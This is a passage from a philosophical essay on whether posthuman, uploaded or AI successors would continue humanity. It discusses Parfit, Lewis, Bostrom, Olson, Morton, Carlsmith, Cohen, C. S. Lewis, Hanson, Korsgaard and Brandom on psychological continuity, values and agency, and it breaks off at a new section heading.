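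On this account, an artificial mind formed from human culture could have some link to millions of people but strong connectedness to none of them. If we counted links to humanity as a whole, such a mind might well have more than any living person, since no living person has taken in so much of what others have thought. The strangers from the distant planet would have no links at all. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that philosophers define psychological continuity in terms of later mental states depending causally on earlier ones, and the strangers' honesty, though it resembles ours, was not caused by it.

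Parfit was reluctant to extend Relation R to different people. In his reply to Lewis he wrote that, as things are, it does not hold between them, and in *Reasons and Persons* he says that after his death only less direct relations will remain, such as other people's memories of his life and things done on his advice. Moore and Gottlieb, in their lecture notes on Parfit, *Never forget where you came from*, allow that shared memories and feelings relate us to other future people in ways similar to Relation R. Parfit's definitions do not obviously rule out extending the relation to different people. He wanted to describe psychological continuity without presupposing who is the same person as whom, so he could not exclude teaching merely because teacher and pupil are different people. He could say that a pupil has too few connections to the teacher, but his threshold depends on the normal number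 over a day in one life. There is no comparable normal number between generations, so anyone who applies the account to a lineage has to choose one.

### An illustration: 90 per cent at each step

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that we can count links, that each generation keeps 90 per cent of the links its parents had to any earlier generation, and that new beliefs, skills and habits replace the rest. Suppose also that a generation is strongly connected to the original one if it keeps at least half of the original links. After *n* generations, the share that remains is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 53 per cent after six generations and 48 per cent after seven, so the seventh generation after the original is the first not strongly connected to it. After fifty generations, or 1,250 years at 25 years per generation, about 0.5 per cent of the links remain, or five in every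 thousand.

Yet each generation shares 90 per cent of its links with the one before, so the first generation is psychologically continuous, in Parfit's sense, with both the fiftieth and the five-hundredth.

This makes continuity seem too easy to achieve. If each generation kept only 60 per cent of what it inherited, less than 3 per cent of the original would remain after seven steps and almost nothing after fifty. If each kept 99 per cent, about 60 per cent would remain after fifty steps. Both lineages would count as continuous, though the first would have forgotten its founders completely and members of the second could probably hold a conversation with them. Animals also inherit most of their fears and appetites from their parents. If those count as links, and any cause will do, including genes, a long enough chain would make us psychologically continuous with ancestral fish, which nobody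 thinks we continue in the sense that matters.

Connectedness, by contrast, is too strict. If the threshold were half, people today would not continue the people of about 175 years ago, though most of us regard the time since then as ordinary human history. Lowering the threshold only postpones the problem, since even at 1 per cent the lineage would no longer continue its first members after 44 steps.

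The arithmetic assumes that every link is equally likely to disappear, but in real traditions some links are more likely to survive than others. If parents always passed on a central 30 per cent, such as counting, storytelling and infant care, connectedness would never fall below 30 per cent. Written records also let links return after skipping generations. A student who works through Euclid today has thoughts that many of her ancestors never had. Brains do not usually recover memories forgotten for fifty generations, so in this respect a literate population may keep its past better than a very old individual could.

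### Methuselah

Lewis faced the same difficulty within a single life. Gilmore reports that he defined a person as a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages. A person-stage is a short temporal part of a person, such as her Tuesday afternoon. Each stage must be R-related to all the others, and the stages must not belong to a larger collection that also meets this condition. A chain of stages is not enough, because its first and last stages might not be directly connected.

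Lewis supposed that the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, changed so steadily in memory and character that no two of his stages more than 137 years apart were R-related. No stretch of his life longer than 137 years can then be a person, and a shorter stretch is not a person either, because it is not maximal. So one person lasts from Methuselah's birth until he is 137, another begins and ends a day later, and so on. On his 300th birthday, a great many of these persons share one body.

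*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts Lewis's view with the standard psychological theory, on which a future person can be you, and can have what matters in your survival, without any connectedness to you now. On that theory, Methuselah is one person throughout his life. Both views have uncomfortable results. On the standard theory, the young Methuselah should look forward to the pleasures of an old man to whom he has no psychological connection, while on Lewis's, there are many overlapping people in what seems to be one life. If we applied Lewis's rule to a lineage, there would be many overlapping humanities, each a few generations long, and no date on which one gave way to the next.

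The philosopher Shelly Kagan has imagined himself as a Methuselah whose values also change. Big Questions Online quotes him describing how he begins to lose his compassion at around age 300 and is completely self-absorbed by 500. Counting psychological links would give the loss of his compassion the same weight as the loss of his interest in philosophy or his taste for raisins, though most people would mind losing their compassion much more.

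Parfit's position was between Lewis's and the standard one. He imagined an old man whose Replica has lived a separate life for forty years, and thought the man's relation to this Replica was better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. This suggests a graded answer for lineages too, in which the people of the year 3000 might continue us to a considerable extent, and those of the year 30,000 hardly at all. Such an answer fits the illustration better than a simple yes or no.

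### Becoming posthuman

Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* replies to a version of the strict view. The ethicist Walter Glannon argued that living for 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not keep someone the same person for that long. Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that enhancement could improve memory too. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults cannot remember being very small and small children do not make plans for their forties.

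Bostrom thinks it is easier to see how a person could survive a great extension of her life than radical changes to her thoughts and feelings. If he learned that a scientist would stop his cells from ageing overnight, he might worry that the procedure would go wrong, but not that its success would end his existence. With radical mental changes, he thinks the case for survival is strongest if they happen gradually, leave memories and attachments in place, and add capacities without removing old ones. The person should also freely and competently choose each step, still be able to use her old abilities from time to time, and be able to see the whole transformation as part of her life story. Bostrom does not think every condition has to hold. We accept migration, changes of career and religious conversion, and he sees no reason to apply a stricter standard to technology.

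He also presents critics with a dilemma. If our standard of identity allows a baby to survive becoming an adult, it should also allow someone to survive becoming posthuman, provided the changes are no more profound. If growing up fails the standard, then failing it is not a misfortune, because we do not pity children for growing up.

This is a good argument about a single transformation. But a baby has no career, marriage or half-finished novel to lose, so an adult may reasonably object more to a change of the same size. And a posthuman who lives for thousands of years might undergo many such transformations, each as acceptable as growing up, and end up in Methuselah's position. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he thinks continuing to develop can be better than dying, even if the psychological connections eventually weaken.

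Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* is more pessimistic. It warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you, and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Parfit would have denied that there is always a hidden fact about whether the original person survives. He thought that once we know how many connections remain and what caused them, the question whether the resulting person is "really" the original may be empty. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that this response creates a problem for transhumanists, who want to use technology to free people from human limits. They usually defend uploading by saying that a person is just a matter of psychological or physical patterns, but that view also makes it less clear why we should want to survive as posthumans. If they return to the ordinary view, on which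 survival plainly matters, they have to explain how becoming posthuman is possible. The paper also mentions the option of finding a reason for transhumanism that does not involve our own survival. People who will die long before any posthumans exist need such a reason anyway.

Most of Bostrom's conditions also don't apply directly to a lineage of separate people. Nobody chooses to be born with posthuman capacities. A posthuman child could learn our languages and continue her parents' friendships, but she would have no earlier memories or abilities to keep.

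### Olson's objections to uploading

Eric Olson, a leading defender of animalism, uses the term "central dogma of transhumanism" for the claim that technology could literally move a person from a human organism to a computer. He argues that even if a computer could support a conscious person, it would not follow that one of us could become that person.

Copying the information from someone's brain to two computers would produce two people with equal claims to be the original. The usual remedy is to say that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it does not branch. Olson finds this arbitrary. He argues that if a scanner harmlessly read a woman's brain and created a copy of her in a computer, she would cease to exist because her continuity had branched, even though she felt nothing. He adds that, for all we know, Martians are doing this to us now.

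Olson also imagines two societies that each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica, because it feels that Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. If uploading moves a person into a computer, both projects should be possible, but the two societies would have to do exactly the same thing.

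Olson regards these puzzles as symptoms of a deeper problem. We seem to be material things, and a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once, so nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. If each of us is an organism, or even a brain, then scanning leaves us where we were, intact or destroyed, and the computer receives only information. Some transhumanists reply that a person is a pattern, which can exist in a brain and then in a computer, as *Moby-Dick* can exist in many printed copies. Olson objects that such a pattern, like the number seventeen, cannot fall asleep, wake up or change its mind, whereas people do all three.

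Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is an ontology of temporal parts like Lewis's, on which some material object consists of your life up to midnight and a computer's existence afterwards. But on the same ontology, another object consists of your life up to midnight and your neighbour's afterwards, and that would not comfort you if you faced a firing squad at dawn. The object that ends in the computer would be of interest only if uploading preserved what matters. Olson tests this by imagining kidnappers who will scan his brain harmlessly, create a computer person just like him, and let him choose which of the two they torture. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much prefer them to torture the computer person, so uploading does not seem to preserve what matters.

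Parfit could accept much of this. He thought we should probably not call a Replica the original person, but he denied that this makes the Replica's existence any worse as a prospect. The torture case is therefore the more serious objection. In that case, however, the human being is still there in the morning with the same body and memories, and we are used to caring about that person. Parfit admitted that his view is hardest to believe when the original and the copy exist together. He attributed this to the difficulty of redirecting one's concern to a life that has already branched off. Olson is not very confident in his reaction and allows that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), he again asks whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it could not move us to a computer.

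The physicist Adrian Kent suggests another reason for caution in *Replication Ethics* (2019). Before the discovery of DNA, he observes, people in some societies might reasonably have concluded that being a child's father just meant accepting the role. Scientists later discovered further facts that many people consider relevant, though others need not. Similarly, Parfit may be right that we now know of nothing more to identity than psychological continuity, but a future science of consciousness could uncover something else that people care about.

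Olson's metaphysical objections are weaker against the continuity of lineages than against hopes of personal immortality, because one generation can continue another without any person moving to a new body. An upload of our mother could carry on her projects and her jokes even if it were not her.

### Prudence and populations

Parfit found what matters by asking which relation to a future person would justify egoistic concern about that person. If the future person will be in pain, for example, the question is which relation to him a purely selfish man would want not to have. This question is hard to ask about a population. A woman who saves for her old age later gets back what she gave up. But when a generation plants a forest that takes two centuries to mature, the people who pay for it die before anyone can use the timber. They may have excellent reasons for planting it, but those reasons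 are generosity or justice rather than self-interest.

Parfit notes in his reply to Lewis that self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a person's life and belongs to the person as a whole, not to the person at a particular time. "Humanity's self-interest" would have to belong to all generations together, but no one lives through all of them. Moore and Gottlieb conclude from Parfit that the line between concern for our future selves and concern for other people should be less sharp than we normally make it. This would bring posthumans somewhat closer to us, but by making prudence more like ordinary concern for others, which we can also feel for people we have no links to.

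Parfit (1982) answered critics who said that mere psychological continuity has no value by arguing that without connections of memory and intention, we could not act, plan or even think. This is persuasive for a single person, but it does not carry over to a population. Frick's generations each start from scratch, with no links to their predecessors, yet every individual in them can remember, plan and think for a lifetime. Something may be missing from their history, but it is not the ability to act, plan and think that a person without memory would lack.

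Thomas Nagel imagined a community in which everyone over thirty enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the body and makes a Replica that has not aged. Parfit thought the community's members could look forward to the coming year much as we do, because the next Replica will remember their lives and finish what they began. A retiring teacher cannot look forward to her pupils' lives in that way, however much she has influenced them. Of the four kinds of successor, only uploads would offer living people this prospect, and only if Olson is wrong about what uploading preserves.

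## Inheriting human values and passions

A retiring teacher who has spent forty years trying to make children fair-minded and curious would probably rather hand her classroom to a stranger who shares that aim than to a niece who thinks it sentimental. Some philosophers believe we should judge whole populations in a similar way, by whether they care about the same things we do. This connection is narrower than Relation R, which can hold through any memory or habit.

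### Shared values and shared ancestry

The philosopher Adam Morton defends such a view in "Species identity", a post for the Canadian Philosophical Association that develops a theme from his book *Should we Colonize Other Planets?* (2018). Morton assumes, in the spirit of Parfit, that literal identity with a later person should matter less to us than whether that person has our point of view and pursues what we care about. He accepts the consequence that if a future person will have your body but none of your outlook or aims, you should set ordinary prudence aside and work against that person's interests.

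Morton then asks why we should promote the interests of future humans. His two main reasons are that they will see the world much as we do and that they will identify with us, as we identify with them. Neither reason would apply to future humans who tortured children as an art form and thought their ancestors too primitive and deluded to count as "us". If these humans had a rival species that was unrelated to us but supported what we care about most, Morton thinks we should do whatever we can now to help that species.

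The torturers are an awkward test case because they are cruel as well as different from us. We would want to stop anyone from torturing children, whatever their ancestry. A fairer test would be harmless descendants who care only about arranging pebbles in ever larger spirals. Leaving them a planet would wrong nobody, but many of us would feel that something had ended when the last person who cared about anything else died. That reaction supports Morton's idea that descent is not enough.

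It is less clear that shared values are enough without descent. Morton gives us a reason to help the rival species, but we can help someone who shares our cause without thinking that she continues us. He has two reasons for caring about future humans, that they share our outlook and that they identify with us, and either can hold without the other. The strangers from the distant planet share our outlook but cannot identify with us, while descendants who ran a cruel empire in our name would identify with us without sharing our outlook. Identifying with people requires some acquaintance with them, so the second reason depends on part of the history that Morton's example of the rival species seemed to make unnecessary.

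Morton distinguishes values from wants. He writes that what we value is "what we want to be wanted by whoever can promote it". A man who wants a glass of wine need not mind if nobody in the year 3000 wants one, but if he values kindness, he hopes whoever is alive then will want to be kind.

It is harder to say which values are "ours". Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, grants that people in all societies have valued security and some kinds of individual flourishing, loved their kin and felt some empathy for outsiders. Beyond that, he sees much variation and some permanent conflict. A successor could therefore keep all these shared values and still reject others that many living people hold.

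Other writers would give up our values for the sake of something larger. Blackford discusses Ted Chu, who values peace, prosperity and human happiness only insofar as they serve cosmic evolution. Chu hopes this evolution will produce intelligent beings far beyond our understanding. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt that goal unless it serves values we already have. Chu's beings might be magnificent, but on Morton's view that would not give us a reason to leave the planet to them.

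### Development and drift

Morton's more hopeful scenario involves beings who are better than we are at achieving what we value, such as caring for the planet and one another. He doesn't expect them to share all our values, because they will have thought things through more deeply. They may think we were on the right track in a bumbling way. In that case, Morton argues, we should say that "their values are developments of our values" and let them use their better judgement.

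Almost any change of values can look like a development to the people who have undergone it. We can call a change a development if the people who held the earlier values could have come to accept it for reasons. A change that has only causes, such as a famine or a fashion, is drift.

A change in values is most clearly a development when an earlier person could accept it after a conversation. In his essay series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the traditional hope that we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and that he would agree. If so, abolition fulfilled something in Aristotle's own values, and he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent it.

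Other changes are acceptable only in stages. Moral change might sometimes be like a very long mathematical proof, which may be too much to take in at once, though a patient reader can check each line. But imagine a people who honour warriors for protecting children. Their descendants come to honour skill with weapons, then a dance that imitates the fighting, and finally the dancers' costumes. There is some reason for each step, yet the founders could reasonably complain that their descendants had forgotten what the honour was for. So we should ask not only whether each generation accepted the next step, but also whether the founders could endorse the whole route if someone took them through it.

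A third possibility is that Aristotle accepts abolition only after a surgeon rewires his brain. He may then be sincere and even offer good arguments. But his agreement is weak evidence of development if a slightly different operation would have made him defend slavery just as sincerely.

This suggests that we should distrust any process that could have persuaded someone of anything. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith finds that test inadequate. People become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. Conversely, a particular novel might reliably turn altruists into egoists because of its content, without false statements or errors of logic. Readers would afterwards regard the novel as a revelation, but an altruist who hears about it beforehand may regard it as a trap, and there may be no neutral way to decide who is right.

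C. S. Lewis offered a different test in his 1943 lectures, *The Abolition of Man*. A theorist may want to reform the spelling of his language for commercial convenience, as if from outside. A great poet may change the language just as much, but he has loved it since childhood and changes it in its own spirit. Lewis thought moral traditions can develop in the poet's way. A legitimate reformer, in his view, shows that one accepted precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental.

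This describes the case against slavery quite well, but it lets only insiders judge, and every generation is inside its own version of the tradition. The people who honour costumes would say they understand the spirit of the old custom perfectly.

### What we would want if we were wiser

Morton suggests that wiser successors might strive for what we would want if we could think it out well enough. David Lewis's theory of value, which Bostrom used against Agar, relies on a similar idea. Carlsmith calls this kind of theory idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts and reflecting on them.

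Carlsmith doubts that the theory can give one authoritative answer. He asks us to imagine "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says that this is a little like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". He cannot explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. He would tell Carlsmith that creating a field of happy puppies instead of this world would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or his values may have become alien despite his human origins.

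More information might not settle the matter. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who falls in love first, even if both eventually have all the same experiences. Facts alone also don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake.

A person's own preferences may not settle how to idealize her, because she may be uncertain about that too, and her present preferences may be mistaken. Asking which process her idealized self would choose is circular, like choosing the best voting procedure by holding a vote under the best voting procedure. It is also too easy for a process to produce someone who approves of it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will probably see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

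Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but he thinks few of them will want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. This leaves a useful but limited notion of development. Latin developed into both French and Italian, and neither is the uniquely correct outcome. Human values might likewise develop into several incompatible outlooks, each of which we could reach by good reasoning, while the pebble-arrangers' outlook still counts as drift.

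If so, Morton's advice to trust our successors' better judgement needs some qualification. It is easy to follow when they are better at pursuing something we already care about, such as a stable climate, but harder when their judgement differs from ours because they took one reasonable path and another group took a different one. Carlsmith imagines a civilisation of copies of himself that explores what it could come to value. He says he would trust it at first, but less as it became stranger, and would eventually have to decide how far to defer to it. Living people may have to make a similar decision about their successors.

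### Reasons to keep existing values

Agar's preference for the values of our present way of life resembles a more general bias that Cohen (2011) defends in *Rescuing conservatism*, in favour of keeping something valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. G. A. Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism concerns the things that bear value. He thought that if we would happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, we would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

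Bader's (2013) review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for this bias. A thing may have personal value because of its relationship to someone, as a wedding dress does. It may have particular value, so that we should cherish it as the particular valuable thing it is. And we should accept some things as given instead of shaping them to suit ourselves. Cohen applied these ideas to human nature. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes his statement that we have an additional reason to preserve human beings as they are, "which is that they are us".

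The bias can be outweighed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that our present way of life has a value of 10 and that the bias adds 3 because it already exists. A posthuman way of life worth 12 should not replace it, but one worth 14 should. But Bader points out that once the way of life worth 12 exists, the bias applies to it too, raising its value to 15. People who rightly dreaded the change should then apparently be glad that it happened.

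Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a related problem about restoring what has been lost. Cohen wanted to protect All Souls College in Oxford from changes that would destroy its character. Nebel imagines that the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want these changes reversed if they could be, but his principle of preserving existing valuable things gives some reason to keep the record label. The same principle could make each generation cautious about changing its values, but if our descendants drifted into new values that still had some worth, it would favour conserving those values over recovering ours.

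Our attachment to things may explain conservatism better than their existence does. Quigley argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) that we become psychologically attached to things that form part of our lives, and that severing these attachments is painful. This is a good reason not to force new values on living people, but a much weaker objection when a population's values change so slowly that nobody has to give up anything she loves.

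Cohen's view also permits more change than it first appears to. He wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not necessarily every feature. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu note that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity without losing its character, though a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would damage it. They think rising intelligence scores and the long decline in violence are similarly acceptable changes in humans. In a later chapter, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), they consider another defence of human nature, which resembles Williams's loyalty to the species. Both approaches give priority to protecting a character that can survive improvement, which is fairly close to what Morton means by development.

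### One generation's power over the next

People might try to prevent drift by designing successors certain to keep our values. Lewis thought this would be a disaster. He observed that every generation has some power over later ones and resists the power of earlier ones. If one age learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through selective breeding and perfect psychological conditioning, everyone born afterwards would be weaker than their ancestors. This would be true even if they had wonderful machines, because someone else would have already decided how they would use them.

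Teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought the damage had been limited because their methods did not work very well and because they were passing on a morality that they believed applied to themselves. He called this morality, which different traditions have in common, the Tao. The "Conditioners" of the future would have effective methods and would treat values as things to manufacture. They could not appeal to duty in choosing which values to produce, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. Lewis argued that they would end up following their own strongest impulses. He concluded that these rulers would no longer be human in the old sense, and that the people they made would be artefacts.

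Part of this argument seems too strong. A mother who knew exactly how to make her daughter honest could still do so because she valued honesty herself. Lewis allowed for this case in a passage that the CiRCE Institute quotes, where he grants that while we speak from within the Tao, human power over human nature is like an individual's self-control. His charge of arbitrariness therefore applies to Conditioners who have abandoned the Tao, not to everyone who uses powerful methods.

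His point about power does not depend on the Conditioners' motives. If Aristotle's contemporaries had permanently fixed their values, even with the best intentions, there might still be slaves in Athens. Successors who held exact copies of our values and could never revise them would resemble us closely but could not correct our mistakes. That would be a serious loss if we value the habit of correcting mistakes.

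The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with people who want to control their successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that artificial intelligences will be our descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and he says that these genes have been mostly cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving machines tendencies to express and value love, laughter, inquiry and much else, and Hanson expects the machines to pass them on. He compares fearing these machines to forbidding all space travel because the population of space might one day outnumber Earth's.

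Hanson adds that natural selection does not favour putting your own generation ahead of later ones. That may be true, but natural selection does not favour contraception either, and few people take this as a reason to stop using it. Hanson also concludes that machines will have values like ours because people will train them to fit into a human economy. Carlsmith objects that this inference is too quick. A machine might fit in without having such values, just as an employee can be polite to customers for years without caring about them.

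Hanson has a stronger argument that does not depend on what machines will be like. He believes human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly because of competition, chance and new technology rather than reflection, and he expects the values of ordinary human descendants to keep changing in the same way. If drifting from our values is a decisive objection to artificial successors, it should also be an objection to our great-great-grandchildren.

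This does expose a double standard, but we could respond by worrying about both groups. Carlsmith argues that being glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values is not a good reason to leave our descendants alone, because almost anyone is glad to have the values she has. If we produced creatures who wanted to maximise suffering, they would also be glad that we had not interfered. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad to have left us free. That depends on whether the changes since then are developments of their values, which Hanson largely denies.

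Hanson does think some drift is harmful. In Faggella's interview *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing capacities that once helped civilisations adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. Such a successor would be good at surviving, as rats are, but it would not necessarily care about anything we value.

### Choosing to change one's values

People sometimes choose to change their own values, and they do not always regard this as drift. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives you knowledge you could not get without it and changes the standards by which you judge it. Becoming a parent is an example. A woman who would hate to lose her free evenings may find after the birth that she hardly misses them. When she decides whether to have a child, she has to choose between her current preferences and those she expects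 to have later.

Blackford thinks this problem lies behind much of Agar's opposition to radical enhancement. The enhanced person may be delighted with a decision that was wrong by her earlier standards. Societies face the same difficulty, since citizens may welcome the effects of a policy only because it has changed their values. But Blackford points out that people make transformative choices all the time. Most of us already value some openness to change, including change in our values.

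Blackford borrows a distinction between aspiration and adventure from Agnes Callard, who writes about how people acquire new values. A medical student who aspires to become a doctor can learn what her new life will be like by observing doctors. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, and she has much less idea of what she will become. Radical enhancement would at first be a risky adventure because nobody has yet lived through it. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and proceeding gradually, so that people can stop and assess the results along the way. After a few generations there would be role models, and people might then be able to aspire to become posthuman.

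This is sensible advice, though gradual change does not guarantee development. The people who honoured costumes also came to do so gradually. If everyone who takes stock already holds the new values, they will tend to approve of the last step. Taking stock would be more useful if some people still held the older values, others had to answer their objections, and it was still possible to turn back. Even then, the older generation should not always have its way. Blackford notes that if our ancestors had foreseen the future better, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

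### Whether passions would survive

Hanson's list of what machines may inherit includes law and democracy as well as awe and love. These are not all inherited in the same way. Someone can come to support fair trials by reading convincing arguments for them, but nobody comes to love a child that way. A successor could therefore agree with all our principles but lack the passions that made us care about them.

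Human passions might fade in posthumans. Parental love helps infants survive, and curiosity helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger. A mind that produced fully grown offspring and already knew how to stay safe would need neither. But a motive can outlast its original use. Parents still love grown children who are richer and healthier than they are, and people study cosmology even though it doesn't help them find food or avoid danger.

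Blackford describes a similar argument about very long lives. Bernard Williams thought that an immortal person would eventually become unbearably bored. Richard Momeyer replied that some desires, such as those for food and sex, return however often we satisfy them. He added that a being who also kept its curiosity and sense of wonder would always find something new to enjoy. A posthuman who no longer needed to know anything to survive could still want to know why there is a universe. The danger to her curiosity would be getting every answer as soon as she thought of the question, because she might then never wonder about anything for long.

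For love to survive as a motive, a successor also has to care about a friend's welfare for its own sake, even when this is inconvenient. A successor that keeps up friendships only because it has calculated that friends are helpful will stop visiting a sick friend once the visits no longer seem useful. Love could be vulnerable if successors compete with one another, because those that don't spend time caring for friends will have more time for other things.

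The capacity for grief is hard to separate from love, even if people who could restore their friends from stored copies might rarely have occasion to grieve. Nebel contrasts Cohen's view with a theory in Plato's *Symposium*, on which one person's beauty is the same as another's and we should love beauty itself. A being who loved in that way could lose a friend for ever and cheerfully accept an equally charming replacement. Most of us would doubt that it had loved the friend at all. Designers who removed grief to spare their successors pain might therefore unintentionally remove love as well.

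Not every human passion deserves the same protection. Cohen said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, even envy, because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu reply with the case of Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces the envy, changing part of his nature to keep something he values much more. Bader wonders whether a bias in favour of existing good things should come with a bias against existing bad ones. If so, the fact that envy is already part of us might even count against keeping it.

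Losing a valuable passion could be a real loss even if something better took its place. Nebel gives the example of people who can no longer feel sexual pleasure but enjoy intellectual pleasure more than before. We could reasonably regret this change even if they felt better overall, because we hope that people will continue to feel good in the particular ways that we can. Whether successors would have to feel anything at all depends on the role of conscious experience. But a change in their motives would matter either way, because it would change what they do for one another.

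Later generations inherit our kinds of passion, but not the particular people and things we feel them for. Our great-grandchildren will not grieve for our friends, and we do not think less of them for it.

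## Whether a successor's agency would be a continuation of ours

Some philosophers think human agency consists in acting for reasons and changing our commitments when the reasons turn out to be bad. Each generation inherits passions, promises, debts and unfinished arguments, and has to decide what to do about them. A new government, for example, may honour a treaty its predecessors signed, renegotiate it, or withdraw and explain why. On this rationalist view, any being that takes up our commitments and corrects them carries on our agency, whatever kind of body it has. Roden thinks technology could give us descendants who act powerfully in the world but have no use for reasons, promises or even beliefs.

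### Korsgaard on leading one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) draws on Kant to answer Parfit. She grants that there may be no deep fact that makes a woman the same subject of experiences as the person who will have her body next year. But she argues that the woman has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as herself.

Korsgaard starts with what makes someone one agent at a single moment. A woman reading in a chair may be hot and thirsty, tapping her foot, and torn between two plans for the evening, but she is still one agent because she has to act and has only one body to act with. After surgeons cut the nerves joining the two halves of his brain, one patient reached for his wife with one arm and tried to shove her off with the other. If such conflicts between the halves were never settled, he would get nothing done. The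 woman also deliberates as a single person, asking which desire she has reason to act on rather than waiting to see which one wins.

Most of what people choose to do takes time. Someone who decides to bring up a child, for example, has to count on her later self to continue. Korsgaard says that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view that a person leads one life because she is one person.

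Groups can become agents too. Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is just its citizens living together in certain ways. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. People with a shared history make themselves into a state when they adopt a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning for the future. She adds that individual human bodies might not be the basic agents if our technology were different. The people Nagel imagined, who enter a replicating machine once a year, would count as persons because they could carry out plans and keep up friendships.

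Perhaps a series of generations could form one agent in the same way. A country that buries radioactive waste needs its descendants to guard the site for centuries, much as a young doctor needs her older self to finish her training. But the halves of a brain have to cooperate because they share a body, whereas the dead cannot interfere with what the living do. Our descendants could abandon most of our projects and still act effectively, so if they form a single agent with us, it will be largely because they choose to.

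Korsgaard also thinks Parfit's account leaves out the difference between what happens to us and what we do. She gives more weight to beliefs and desires that a person has arrived at or endorsed than to those that have stayed with her since childhood. On this view, a person can change drastically and still be the same person. In many philosophers' stories a mad surgeon alters somebody's character and we feel that the original person has gone, but we might feel differently if the patient had chosen the changes herself. Korsgaard would not object to curing her own cowardice by surgery, provided that she sincerely wanted to be brave and the surgery gave her real courage. She admits that some cases are hard to classify, such as a person who changes completely after a tragedy.

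By the same reasoning, a population that became posthuman through its own deliberation would have a better claim to continue our agency than one manufactured by C. S. Lewis's Conditioners, even if the manufactured people resembled us more closely. A child born with posthuman capacities would not have chosen them, but no child chooses her first language either, and she can later examine what she received and decide what to keep.

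### Inheriting commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom has a detailed account of what it is to take on a commitment and pass it to someone else. In *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, he follows Kant in treating a judgement as bringing obligations. A sailor who says the animal in the harbour is a whale, and therefore a mammal, has to accept that it breathes air and stop calling it a fish. He should also be able to say what entitles him to the claim.

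Brandom models the development of such commitments on the work of a common-law judge. In a passage quoted by the Theopolis Institute, he observes that the concepts of common law get their content from "the record of actually decided cases", not from a founding statement of principle. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that the judge has authority to interpret the law, but also a responsibility to make her interpretation cohere with earlier decisions. She selects a path through those decisions that makes them look like the gradual discovery of a rule implicit from the start.

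Suppose courts have ordered the owners of a bolting horse, a runaway cart and a burst reservoir to pay for the damage. A judge deciding the first case about an exploding steam engine might say that the rule was always about dangerous things people keep for their own benefit, although no earlier judge put it that way. She might also have to call one earlier decision a mistake because it doesn't fit the rule.

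Posthumans could treat human history as this judge treats her precedents. They might overrule us on almost everything, but they would consider themselves obliged to explain where we went wrong and what we were aiming at. They would not have to resemble us to do this. This relation also suggests why history should matter to continuation. The strangers from the distant planet share our values, but our past decisions are not precedents for them. On this view, if they found our libraries and felt bound to answer our arguments, they would begin to continue our agency, even though they do not descend from us.

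One difficulty is that the judge chooses which past decisions to include in the history. The people in the earlier example who came to honour dancers' costumes could likewise select events from their past that make the founders seem to have been moving towards honouring costumes all along. In a real court, lawyers for the losing side can object to a self-serving account of the precedents, but the founders of a tradition are usually dead and cannot object. So a successor's sincere belief that it is carrying on our commitments is not enough to show that it is. We still have to ask whether we could have accepted its account of what we were doing.

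### Reason without the human animal

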